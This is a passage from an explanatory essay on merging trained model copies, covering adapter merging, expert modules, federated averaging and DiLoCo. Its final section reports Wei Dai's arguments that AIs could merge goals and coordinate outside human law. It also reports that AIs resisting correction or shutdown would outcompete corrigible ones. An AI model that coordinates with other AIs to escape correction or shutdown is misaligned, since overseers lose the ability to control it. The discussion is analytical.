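Rakotonirina and colleagues ran a better test, using documents the base model had probably never seen, such as fictional patient records, company earnings reports and support notes for IBM software. They trained one adapter per document for a Qwen3 model with eight billion weights and averaged the adapters of the documents a search returned. The table shows two of their five tests.

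| Score (%) | Earnings reports (FinQA) | Technical support (TechQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| Correct document in the prompt | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| Adapter for the correct document | 49.0 | 74.3 |
| Adapter for the top search result | 34.5 | 57.4 |
| Average of the adapters for the top three results | 4.9 | 23.5 |
| One adapter trained on all the documents | 13.0 | 40.0 |

A single adapter for the right document worked well, and on the technical questions it was as good as giving the model the text. But the average of three adapters scored only about two points higher than the base model with no documents, so merging had removed almost all the knowledge each adapter added. On QuALITY, a test of questions about long stories and articles, the score fell more slowly, from 70.8% with one adapter to 44.2% with ten. The base model scores 43.6% without documents.

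Dilution could explain why the knowledge vanishes so suddenly. Suppose the base model scores a wrong answer 3 points above the correct one, and an adapter raises the correct answer's score by 5. With that adapter alone, the correct answer wins by 2. Averaging it with a second adapter that affects neither score halves the boost to 2.5, so the wrong answer wins by half a point and the fact is lost, even though half of the adapter's change remains. Skills may be less fragile because a partly improved method still gets some problems right.

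Rakotonirina and colleagues tried other ways of merging the adapters, including TIES and concatenation, which adds the adapters in full, and found no significant improvement over averaging. Larger adapters didn't help either. With ten documents, scores on the earnings reports were near 5% at every adapter size, so the problem doesn't seem to be a lack of capacity in the adapters. Training one adapter on all 380 earnings reports together gave 13.0%, which is poor but more than twice the score from merging three adapters. Apart from putting the text in the prompt, Cartridges was the only method they tried that could handle many documents. It trains a short block of internal numbers for each document, which the model uses as if it had already read a compressed version of the text, and places the blocks side by side without averaging them. Another method also placed compressed documents side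 by side but lost accuracy as the number of documents grew, so avoiding averaging wasn't enough on its own.

A search engine also returns irrelevant documents, and their adapters might cause the damage. Back and colleagues ruled this out by merging only adapters that a question needed. They wrote questions about 15 recent research papers and used TIES to merge one to five of the correct adapters. The score fell with each adapter they added.

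The results from Back and colleagues also help to explain why Su and colleagues could add adapters in full. When Back and colleagues concatenated three adapters, the merged model collapsed. Multiplying each factor by 1/√3, which divides each product by three, restored most of the lost performance. Su and colleagues had trained each adapter for only one pass over a few short texts, so the adapters' changes were probably small enough to add in full. As with the full specialists in the previous section, merging seems safest when the models have learned little.

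Zhu and colleagues argue against weighting adapters equally. If one document contains the answer and two are distractions, an equal merge keeps too little of the first document's adapter and too much of the others. They trained a small network to set the weights for each question, using training data they made by removing one adapter at a time from a merge and measuring how much the answer got worse. The gains over Su and colleagues' method were modest and inconsistent. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the score rose from 28.1% to 29.9% for a small Qwen model and fell from 29.2% to 28.2% for a small Llama model. Even perfect weights would solve only part of the problem. When one adapter gets nearly all the weight, the system has selected a document instead of merging several, and when a question needs three documents, each adapter still gets only about a third of the weight.

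Merging adapters that strangers have published looks no easier. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) warns that methods that tune the merge to a new task have several difficulties with realistic collections, whose adapters are varied and often poorly documented.

### Reasoning from one merged fact to another

In *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether merged adapters can combine facts that were learned separately. For example, if Ada is married to Ben and Ben lives in Oslo, then Ada's spouse lives in Oslo. They made up 100 such chains, trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where each spouse lives, and combined the two. Some versions used invented names, and others used famous people with false spouses, so the base model couldn't know the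 answers.

One way to combine the adapters is to give them fixed, equal weights. Another, called Arrow, sets the weights for each input by comparing it with the patterns that each adapter responds to. With either method, the combined adapters answered fewer than 10% of the two-step questions correctly. This was true for six base models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, even when the prompt told the model to reason step by step. An adapter trained directly on the two-step questions scored 100%.

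Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on a simplified transformer with a single layer. Let v be the list of numbers that represents the question "Who is Ada's spouse?" inside the model. The smallest change to the output weights that replaces the old answer with the new one is

ΔW = (new answer − old answer) × vᵀ / ‖v‖²

Multiplying ΔW by v gives exactly the difference between the two answers, because vᵀv = ‖v‖². For another question, represented by u, the effect of ΔW is proportional to the overlap between u and v. "Where does Ada's spouse live?" overlaps with both training questions, sharing "Ada" and "spouse" with one and "live" with the other. If the overlaps are 0.6 and 0.4, the merged adapters push the output 0.6 of the way towards "Ben" and 0.4 of the way towards "Oslo", without the model ever looking up where Ben lives.

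This gets worse if the second adapter has learned a second address, for example that Dev lives in Lima. The two-step question mentions neither Ben nor Dev, so it overlaps equally with both facts, and the adapter pushes equally towards Oslo and Lima. Changing how much weight each adapter gets can't fix this, because the second adapter has no information about which spouse the question concerns.

The argument is correct for the simplified model, but it isn't really an argument against merging, because an adapter trained on both facts together could also only add some mixture of the two corrections and would fail in much the same way. Chen and colleagues' results point in this direction. With invented names and places, a single adapter trained on both sets of facts scored 0% on the two-step questions for five of the six base models and 3% for the sixth, so the failure of merging there is much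 less surprising.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, since Chen and colleagues describe using step-by-step prompts only for the combined adapters. They also cite earlier work in which models that had all their weights trained on both facts could answer two-step questions by writing out the steps. So joint training may have an advantage over merging when the model can reason in writing, but this experiment doesn't measure it.

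Chen and colleagues then found a way to make the combination work. They trained each adapter on its own facts about famous people and on examples about invented people. These examples included both kinds of single fact, as well as two-step questions with worked solutions that state and answer the question for each step in turn. The test questions were still about the famous people.

| Extra training for the two adapters | Two-step accuracy across the six models (%) |
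|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 |
| Single facts and two-step questions with direct answers | 1 to 12 |
| Single facts and worked solutions, in one adapter only | 9 to 35 |
| Single facts and worked solutions, in both adapters | 74 to 95 |
| Worked solutions to related questions, such as where someone's spouse studies | 43 to 92 |

This is the best evidence in these experiments that separately learned facts can work together. Neither adapter had learned both facts about any famous person, so the model could score well only by drawing on both adapters. The worked solutions probably help because each step repeats a question in the form that one of the adapters learned. The first question is who Ada's spouse is, which the first adapter can answer, and the second is where Ben lives, which the second adapter can answer.

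For the merge to succeed, developers have to know in advance what kind of reasoning the merged model will need and train both adapters on it. The exact relations matter less, as the last row shows, so a broad set of worked examples might cover many kinds of question. Newer and larger models reason at length by default and might not need this training, but in Chen and colleagues' study, models distilled for reasoning did no better without it than ordinary ones.

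The high scores also depended on Arrow, which sets the merging weights separately for each input. Fixed weights did much worse. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and invented names and places, the adapter trained on the two-step questions scored 100% alone. Merging it with the two single-fact adapters lowered the score to 65% with Arrow and 5% with equal weights. So the experiment mostly supports keeping the adapters separate and choosing between them as needed.

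### Choosing between modules instead of averaging them

Back and colleagues tested this idea with a phone book too long for one adapter to learn. They split it among many small adapters with the same total number of weights as one large adapter, and always used the adapter that held the right entry. Accuracy stayed high, while the large adapter had run out of capacity. Separate adapters can therefore hold more than a single adapter of the same total size, as long as something picks the right one.

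Picking the right adapter is difficult. On the questions about research papers, Back and colleagues chose the adapter whose paper was most similar to the question, as in ordinary document search. Scores dropped substantially and could be lower than those of a single adapter trained on all the papers. Merging the three most likely adapters with TIES brought the score back to about the level of the single adapter. In this case merging reduced the harm from choosing the wrong adapter, although it also reduced what the model knew from each paper.

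The same trade-off appeared with long stories, where each adapter had learned one part of the text. Without the story, a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights scored 13.1 on a measure of overlap between its answer and the correct one. The most relevant adapter alone raised this to 20.0, and a merge of the top three raised it to 22.4. One adapter trained on the whole story reached 27.1, and putting the story in the prompt gave 33.8. The choice of adapter explains some of the shortfall, but cutting a story into parts probably also loses connections between them.

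Some large language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has several alternative blocks of hidden units, called expert modules. A router, which is a small set of weights, scores the modules for each word and sends the word to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines the modules' outputs but keeps their weights separate. The main benefit is less computation. For example, Song and Zheng list DeepSeek-V2 as having 236 billion weights, of which it uses 21 billion at a time. Developers normally train all the modules and the router together, on all the data.

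*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, describes how to train the modules separately. The aim is to let organisations contribute to a model without handing over their data. It works as follows:

1. The developers train an ordinary model with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens of public text. This is the anchor that all the modules share.
2. Each data owner takes a copy of the anchor and continues pretraining it on 50 billion tokens of their own data.
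3. The developers combine the resulting modules in one mixture-of-experts model.
4. As an optional last step, they train the router on five billion tokens.

The version built from eight datasets, one public and seven standing in for private ones, has 37 billion weights. It uses 20 billion of them for each word, with four of its eight modules active.

Adding one data owner's module doesn't change the weights of the others, so it doesn't dilute the knowledge stored in them. Withdrawing a dataset is also easy in principle, because the developers can delete its module. Merging offers neither advantage. In the simplest scheme that *FedMosaic* (2026) considers for private documents, each owner uploads an average of its relevant document adapters and a server adds these averages together. This keeps the original text private but brings back the problem of merging adapters that hold different facts.

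Joint training is the natural benchmark for separate training, but the benchmark can match either the computation or the data. With four datasets, *FlexOlmo* reports an average score on 24 tasks of 46.3 for a jointly trained mixture-of-experts model that matches the computation but uses half the data, and 51.5 for one that uses all the data and twice as much computation. The choice therefore changes the benchmark by about five points. Neither comparison tests whether the model can answer questions that need facts from two owners' data. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this might require training on worked examples, though their adapters were far smaller than these modules and learned from far less text.

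The first of two remaining limitations is that the modules need the same anchor. Each module reads and writes the lists of numbers that the anchor's layers pass along, and a module trained from a different anchor would be fitted to a different arrangement of those numbers. Developers could try to align the two arrangements first, but alignment has so far damaged much of the knowledge in merged language models. Routed modules therefore support the same-model and central-model claims but do little to support the different-origins claim.

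The second drawback is that the model grows with every module. Seven additional modules took it from 7 billion to 37 billion weights, or about 4.3 billion each. A model with a hundred modules would have more than 400 billion weights. The computation for each word need not grow, since the router could still pick four, but the router would have many more ways to pick the wrong ones.

Small adapters take up much less storage. Su and colleagues' adapters need 4.7 megabytes per document for a model with eight billion weights, so adapters for a million documents would need 4.7 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) still treats this as a large storage burden and instead trains a few shared adapters, which a router mixes differently for each document.

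Storage is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a central AI with very many specialised copies. The AI could keep an adapter from every copy and lose nothing the copies had learned. But it could use what a copy had learned only when the router loaded the right adapter, and combining many adapters to answer one question would cause the same losses as merging.

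## Averaging copies again and again while they train

Merging specialists once, after training, often loses much of what they learned. Copies can instead average their weights many times during training and restart from the average each time, which keeps them from drifting far apart. Hinton describes this process. Averaging more often keeps the copies closer together, but they must send much more data and so need fast connections.

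### Averaging at every step

Developers usually train large models with data parallelism, in which copies of the model average their gradients at every step. The copies are identical after each step, so their weights never need merging.

Adding copies brings diminishing returns, even with perfect connections between them. Each copy's gradient is a noisy estimate of the best direction, because it comes from a small sample of text. If the noise has variance V, averaging over K copies reduces the variance to V/K. Once the noise is small, more copies hardly improve the direction, and the model still takes only one step per average.

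*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) measured this with a language model of 150 million weights. One copy reached a perplexity of 16.23 on held-out web text. Eight copies that averaged their gradients at every step processed eight times as much text in the same time and reached 15.30. A single copy that trained for eight times as many steps, on the same amount of text as the eight copies, reached 14.72. The extra text therefore improved the parallel copies' perplexity by about 60% as much as it improved the single copy's. Hinton's thousand students would probably learn less than one student who took all thousand courses in turn, but they would finish a thousand times sooner.

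Averaging at every step also requires very fast connections. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a model with 405 billion weights, the size of the largest Llama 3 model, at several sites. To spend half their time computing, the sites needed a connection of 126.5 gigabits per second if they averaged at every step, but 2 gigabits per second was enough if they averaged once every 100 steps.

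### Federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues, who ran the early experiment on averaging two digit readers, used the idea in 2016 to train models on mobile phones. A phone holds typed messages and photos that its owner may not want to upload, and it often has a slow connection. In federated averaging, each round works as follows:

1. A server sends the current weights to a random selection of devices.
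2. Each device trains its copy on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each device sends its new weights to the server, while the data stays on the device.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each device in proportion to its number of examples, and starts the next round from the result.

If device k has n_k examples, the K selected devices have n in total, and θ_k is the list of weights that device k sends back, the new shared weights are

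θ_new = (n₁/n) θ₁ + (n₂/n) θ₂ + … + (n_K/n) θ_K

Suppose the hill branch of the courier company trained on 300 deliveries to reach (6, 2), and the stairs branch trained on 100 to reach (4, 5). The average weighted by number of deliveries is (5.5, 2.75), which is closer to the hill specialist than the plain average, (5, 3.5), is. This weighting makes sense because, if each branch took only one gradient step using all its examples, the weighted average would exactly match one model that took the same step on all the data together.

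McMahan and colleagues reported that federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than averaging gradients at every step. It also worked when most devices had pictures of only two of the ten digits, though it then needed many more rounds than when each device had a random mix.

### Why copies drift

Differences in the copies' training data cause trouble even in a model so simple that there is never a loss barrier between copies. Suppose the courier model has one weight, w, and predicts w minutes per kilometre. One branch makes only 1-kilometre trips that take 2 minutes, and the other makes only 3-kilometre trips that take 18 minutes. The first branch's squared error is (w − 2)², and the second's is (3w − 18)² = 9(w − 6)².

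The average loss is lowest at w = 5.6. Copies that average their gradients at every step settle there because the two branches' gradients, 7.2 and −7.2, cancel. But if each copy trains until it has learned its own trips perfectly, the first reaches w = 2 and the second w = 6, and their average is 4. When they restart from 4, they return to 2 and 6, and the average is 4 again. The mean squared error stays at 20, although it would be 7.2 at w = 5.6. The second branch should count for more because its trips are longer, so the same error in w adds more to the loss, but averaging the finished weights counts both branches equally.

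Neural networks have this problem as well as the loss barriers between distant weights. Song and Zheng's bound on the harm from averaging grows with the square of the distance between the weights. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018), Yue Zhao and colleagues tested an extreme case in which each device had data from only one class, and accuracy fell by up to about 55%. Accuracy fell more when the copies' weights were further apart, and that distance depended on how much each device's mix of classes differed from the overall mix. Giving every device a shared sample equal to 5% of the data raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 30%.

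Researchers have also tried to correct the drift without sharing data. SCAFFOLD, which Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the direction in which each copy moves. Copy k keeps a record c_k of its own recent gradient, and the server keeps the average of all these records, c. At each step the copy replaces its gradient g_k with

g_k − c_k + c

Subtracting the copy's own record removes what is specific to its data, and adding the average record supplies an estimate of the gradient over all the data. At w = 5.6 in the example, the first copy's gradient and record are both 7.2, and the average of the two copies' records is 0. The corrected gradient is 0, so the copy stays at the best value however many steps it takes. SCAFFOLD requires the copies to exchange these records as well as their weights, which roughly doubles the communication.

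A simpler correction, FedProx, adds a penalty for moving away from the shared weights. With a penalty of nine times the squared distance, the average of the two courier copies would settle at about 5.33, much closer to 5.6 than before. A larger penalty would bring the average closer still, but each copy would learn less in a round.

### Hundreds of steps between averages

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to train language models at several sites with slow connections between them. Their method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), is a variant of federated averaging with two optimisers, one inside the other. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

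1. Every site starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own part of the data for H steps, usually 500. This inner optimiser is AdamW, a standard method that adapts the step size for each weight.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared weights. The average of these differences is the outer gradient, Δ.
4. The outer optimiser uses Δ to update the shared weights, and all the sites restart from the result.

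With k sites, the outer gradient is

Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_k)]

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the plain average of the copies, as in federated averaging when every device has the same amount of data. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly and used Nesterov momentum instead, which also takes account of earlier rounds. With their settings and the usual form of the method, the server keeps a running total v and computes

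v_new = 0.9 v + Δ

θ_new = θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 v_new)

In the courier example, the shared weights are (4, 2), the copies reach (6, 2) and (4, 5), and Δ is (−1, −1.5). In the first round v_new equals Δ, so the weights move by 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 times the average change, to about (5.33, 4.0). If the copies raise a by another 1 on average in the second round, momentum from the first round adds to the change and a rises by about 1.9. If they lower a by 1 instead, it falls by only about 0.76. The outer optimiser amplifies changes that continue from round to round and dampens ones that reverse.

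Douillard and colleagues point out that several familiar methods are special cases of this scheme.

| Method | Steps between averages | Number of averages | How the shared weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1 | One per step | One step along the average gradient |
| Federated averaging | Often several passes over the local data | Many | Replaced by the average |
| DiLoCo, main experiment | 500 | 128 | Moved by the average change plus momentum |
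| Model soup | All of them | 1 | Replaced by the average |

In the main experiment, eight copies of the model with 150 million weights reached a perplexity of 15.02. Eight copies that averaged their gradients 500 times as often did worse, at 15.30. A single copy reached 16.23 and the model that trained eight times as long reached 14.72, so a score of 15.02 is about 80% of the way from the single copy to the longer-trained model.

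The result is good evidence of pooling because the copies trained on different kinds of text. Douillard and colleagues used a pretrained model's internal representations to group the training text into eight clusters by content, and gave each copy one cluster. The final perplexity was 15.02 with these clusters and 15.08 with a random split, so the clustering did no lasting harm, though it slowed training at first.

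Differences in the data probably explain why this seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results. A network that sees only pictures of cats can get every answer right by always answering "cat", which is useless for any other picture. But a copy that reads mostly about sport still has to learn grammar, common words and a lot of general knowledge that the other copies also need.

All the copies in the main experiment started from a model that had already trained for 24,000 steps. This head start made little difference, since perplexity was only about 0.1 worse when Douillard and colleagues started from random weights. Frankle and colleagues found with image networks that copies trained separately from the same random weights usually can't be usefully averaged. Averaging every 500 steps apparently gives the copies enough shared training history for averaging to work.

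Averaging the copies less often makes the result somewhat worse. Douillard and colleagues tried intervals from 50 to 2,000 steps, and perplexity was 2.9% higher at 1,000 steps than at 50. They also randomly left copies out of some averages. Perplexity rose by only 2.1% even when each copy missed half of the averages and the copies trained on different clusters of data.

The comparison with data parallelism may make DiLoCo look better than it is. Douillard and colleagues tuned the outer optimiser but kept the inner settings unchanged, and the data-parallel model had to use batches of about four million tokens. Charles and colleagues later found that large batches hurt data parallelism much more than DiLoCo, so they tuned the batch size and step size for each method separately.

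### More copies and longer intervals

Charles and colleagues compared tuned versions of DiLoCo and data parallelism on the same total amount of text, so with eight copies, each copy read an eighth of it. They used models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, then checked their predictions on models with 4 billion and 10 billion. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than data parallelism's when the copies averaged every 30 steps.

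| Weights in the model | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

More copies made the result worse, but the damage shrank as the models grew. With eight copies, the gap narrowed with each increase in size, though it was still about 1% at 2.4 billion weights. This is encouraging for the same-model claim, because the models that matter most are much larger than these.

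Part of DiLoCo's success doesn't come from combining copies. Charles and colleagues also ran it with a single copy, which has nothing to average but still applies the outer momentum every 30 steps. The single copy beat data parallelism at every size, by 0.4% at 2.4 billion weights. Eight copies were about 1.5% worse than the single copy. But at 10 billion weights, two copies had the same loss as one, so splitting the text between them did no measurable harm.

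Charles and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results, in which N is the number of weights and M the number of copies:

loss ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Doubling the number of copies multiplies the loss by 2^0.0116, an increase of about 0.8%. The developer can offset this by making the model about 8.5% larger, since 1.085^(−0.0985) is about 0.992. For a thousand copies, which is closer to what Hinton describes, the formula predicts a loss 8% higher than for one copy, and the model would have to be about 2.3 times as large to offset it. This extrapolates far beyond eight copies, and the formula leaves out the finding that splitting raises the loss less in larger models. As a rough estimate, it suggests that a developer could afford the larger model.

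Charles and colleagues tried averaging every 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps. From 5 steps upwards, loss rose only slowly as the interval grew, and more slowly in larger models. Averaging at every step gave the worst results, probably because DiLoCo then applies its outer momentum at every step on top of AdamW's own momentum, which ordinary data parallelism does not do.

### The largest models trained this way

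*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2026) later removed the requirement that copies wait for each other. Each copy trains at its own speed and sends its weights in 24 pieces, one piece per step. A central program averages the weights from whichever copies have sent them. With eight copies, a model with five billion weights trained on a trillion tokens scored an average of 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data-parallel training. The two methods also scored about the same at nine billion weights.

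The main benefit of training separate copies is that a broken chip stops only one of them. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, eight separate copies did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for data parallelism, even when data parallelism could continue with fewer chips.

The Google team also tested what happens when the central program doesn't wait for every copy. They trained a model with two billion weights, using eight copies that ran at different speeds. When the program waited for all eight, the model scored 54.4 on text and 37.6 on images. When it updated the shared weights as soon as any copy sent an update, it usually had only one copy to include, and the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. A short wait that let more copies join each average raised them to 55.3 and 37.0. So the number of copies in each average matters, and a central AI that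 absorbed its copies one at a time might do considerably worse than one that absorbed them together.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google also used this method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and the model matched one trained at a single site on standard tests.

The largest such model with detailed published results seems to be Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which has 72 billion weights. The researchers trained it over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight high-end graphics cards could join, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain. At least 70 took part over the run, but at most 20 contributed to each average, and the mean was 16.9.

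Each participant trained for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and the exchange took about 70 seconds. To keep the exchange short, each participant sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 weights, rounded to 2 bits each. It stored the rest and added most of it to the next round's change, so small changes that kept going in the same direction were eventually sent.

A program called Gauntlet checked the contributions by measuring how much each one lowered the loss on small samples of text. If a contribution helped more on random text than on the participant's assigned text, Gauntlet treated it as suspicious, since the participant might have copied someone else's work. The check relies on each change helping most on the text it came from, so each contribution seems to have contained something specific to its own data.

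Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with two models of similar size that developers had trained in ordinary data centres.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens read | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
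| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B is roughly as good as the other two, although it was trained on less text than either. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. They trained on a newer and probably better-filtered collection of web text, which could hide some damage from infrequent averaging. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and the best models of 2026 are far stronger than any of these three. Google's smaller experiments used the same data for both methods, so they are better evidence that averaging every few dozen steps does little harm to the model. Covenant-72B adds evidence that the method still works at a much larger size.

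Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *DiLoCoX* that their system can pretrain a model with 107 billion weights over connections of 1 gigabit per second with "negligible degradation" in how well training converges. In a March 2026 press release, 0G Labs (2026), whose staff worked on the system with China Mobile, called this the largest decentralised model on record. The company also announced a new public training run of the same model and promised to publish the weights and test results, which would let outsiders judge its quality. In July 2026, Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) still described a 72-billion-weight run as the record.

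### Testing the trillion-bit figure

These experiments make it possible to test Hinton's figure of a trillion bits per exchange. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits during training, so a full exchange between copies with a trillion weights would take 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, sixteen times his figure.

But suppose a copy has read a million tokens since the last exchange. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits, so the whole text contains at most 1.7 × 10⁷ bits, about a millionth of the message. A model that already predicts text well learns even less from each token. The 10-billion-weight models that Charles and colleagues trained had a loss of about 2.09, or 3 bits per token, so a million tokens would contain only about 3 million bits that such a model couldn't already predict.

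The copy calculates the change to its weights from the text it read, random choices such as the order of that text, and its starting weights, which the other copies also have. The change therefore can't give the other copies more information about the world than the text would. The copy could instead send them the text, which is about 2 megabytes, to train on.

The same calculation for real training runs gives very different ratios. The DiLoCo row assumes that copies send 16 bits per weight.

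| | Text one copy reads between averages | Most information in that text | Size of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model with a trillion weights | 1 million tokens | 1.7 × 10⁷ bits | 1.6 × 10¹³ bits |
| DiLoCo, 150 million weights | 262 million tokens | 3.9 × 10⁹ bits | 2.4 × 10⁹ bits |
| Covenant-72B | 11.8 million tokens | 2.1 × 10⁸ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits |

The message is a million times as large as the text in the first row and 74 times as large in the last row. In the DiLoCo row, it is smaller than the text. The message's size depends on the number of weights and how the developers compress them, so it doesn't measure how much a copy has learned.

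Most of the bits that machines exchange in ordinary training turn out to be unnecessary. Covenant-72B's participants compressed their changes more than 146-fold and sent them once every 30 steps, so they sent over 4,000 times fewer bits than if they had exchanged full gradients at every step, and the model still worked.

Hinton's comparison with human speech is also based on transmission speed, but the advantage of averaging is in learning time. People can already send each other a million tokens in a second by emailing about ten novels, but the recipient then needs about 50 hours to read them at 250 words a minute. Copies of a model gain a great deal from averaging because each one receives the result of the others' reading without doing the reading. With a thousand copies, each avoids almost all of the computation that learning from all the copies' text would take. This advantage over people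 is real and probably enormous, but measuring it requires testing what the averaged model can do.

### Copies that do different jobs

In all these language-model experiments, the copies were all trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, and their weights were averaged at least once every 2,000 steps. Under those conditions, copies do pool what they learn, in models with at least up to 72 billion weights. The central-model claim involves copies that work as lawyers, engineers or managers, perhaps for months, before the central AI absorbs what they have learned.

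The amount of experience may not be the problem. Between averages, each DiLoCo copy trained on 500 batches of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or 262 million tokens. An AI worker reading and writing 50 tokens a second would need about two months of continuous work to get through that many. But each DiLoCo step averages over 512 unrelated passages, so the quirks of any one passage largely cancel. An AI lawyer would learn from a long stream of similar cases, and if it updated its weights after every case, it would take many more steps and probably drift further.

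Jobs may also lack a common measure of success. Federated averaging weights each copy by its number of examples, which makes sense if every example counts equally towards one loss. It is less clear how to weigh a lawyer's won case against an engineer's working bridge design, and the choice determines whose changes survive when the copies' changes conflict. Conflicts may be rare if the jobs share most of their knowledge, as the DiLoCo text clusters did, but if they share little, the outcome may be closer to that of Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where each device had examples of only one class.

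Frequent averaging would help limit how far the copies drift apart. A central AI whose copies shared its architecture could collect their changes every night and restart each copy every morning from the shared average. The copy working as a lawyer would then start the day with the engineer copy's changes as well as its own.

Copies can also train separately and be merged once at the end. Lee and colleagues' Japanese and biomedical specialists each trained on only about two billion tokens, yet merging them once badly damaged the result. The eight DiLoCo copies each trained on more than 33 billion tokens from different clusters of text, but they averaged their weights 128 times along the way, and the final model was better than any copy could have become by training on its share alone. The comparison is loose because the two experiments also differ in model size and step size.

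## Whether merging combines goals as well as knowledge

In every training run that averaged copies repeatedly, all the copies were trained on the same objective, so nobody had to decide what goal the merged model should have. Wei Dai's argument for merging, in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list about superhuman AI, starts from AIs with different goals. Dai compares two such AIs to two companies that would gain from cooperating. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each hides information from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get employees to serve the company's interests instead of their own.

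Dai suggested that two AIs could build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and property to it. They would need to check the new AI only while building it, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what program an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

The two AIs could have different architectures and developers, because the plan only requires the new AI to have the right goals and doesn't involve averaging weights. So the claim that AIs with different origins can merge their goals doesn't depend on whether researchers can align the weights of separately trained networks.

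### What a compromise goal would look like

Dai's proposal uses utility functions. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If the two AIs have utility functions U_A and U_B, the new AI maximises

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the two AIs agree on.

It is hard to choose a w that both AIs would accept. Suppose A wants as many paperclips as possible, B wants as many staples as possible, and each owns 50 tonnes of steel. A tonne makes 1,000 paperclips or 900 staples. If they work separately, they make 50,000 paperclips and 45,000 staples. A merged AI with w = ½ would turn all 100 tonnes into paperclips, because each tonne adds 500 to U as paperclips and only 450 as staples. B would get no staples, so it would refuse the deal. If they lower w far enough, the merged AI makes only staples. At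 the value of w where a tonne adds the same amount to U either way, the merged AI is indifferent to how it divides the steel.

The problem goes away if each additional item is worth less to an AI than the one before. If utility is the square root of the number of items, a merged AI with w = ½ uses about 53 tonnes of steel for paperclips and 47 for staples. The AIs could also agree to an even split. Either way, merging is worthwhile only if it saves something, such as the steel each AI would have used to guard its stock from the other.

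The AIs may also disagree about facts. In 2008 Dai proposed averaging their beliefs along with their goals, but Andrew Critch later showed that this is generally not the best deal for them. An ideal merged agent would judge A's interests by A's beliefs and B's interests by B's beliefs, and would gradually give more weight to whichever AI had predicted events better. Both AIs would accept this in advance, since each expects its own predictions to be more accurate.

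### Whether AIs could trust the merger

In a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai used the idea again, against a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to people who retire to a foreign country, where they mostly need the locals to respect property rights. He argued that humans could live comfortably on their savings if the same laws that kept peace among the robots also protected humans. Dai answered that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep peace among themselves, so humans couldn't rely on those laws for protection.

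He also saw a problem for AI safety. Some researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that humans can shut them down or change them. An AI without this restriction would have little reason to merge with a corrigible one, since humans could later switch off the merged AI or give it different goals. If merging gives a large competitive advantage, corrigible AIs would lose out to non-corrigible ones.

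The 2023 LessWrong question *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that today's AIs, which are neural networks, may never have explicit utility functions to average. Reading each other's weights might help them no more than looking at each other's brain scans helps people. An AI could run a copy of its partner to see how it behaves, but it would face the same difficulties humans do when they test an AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

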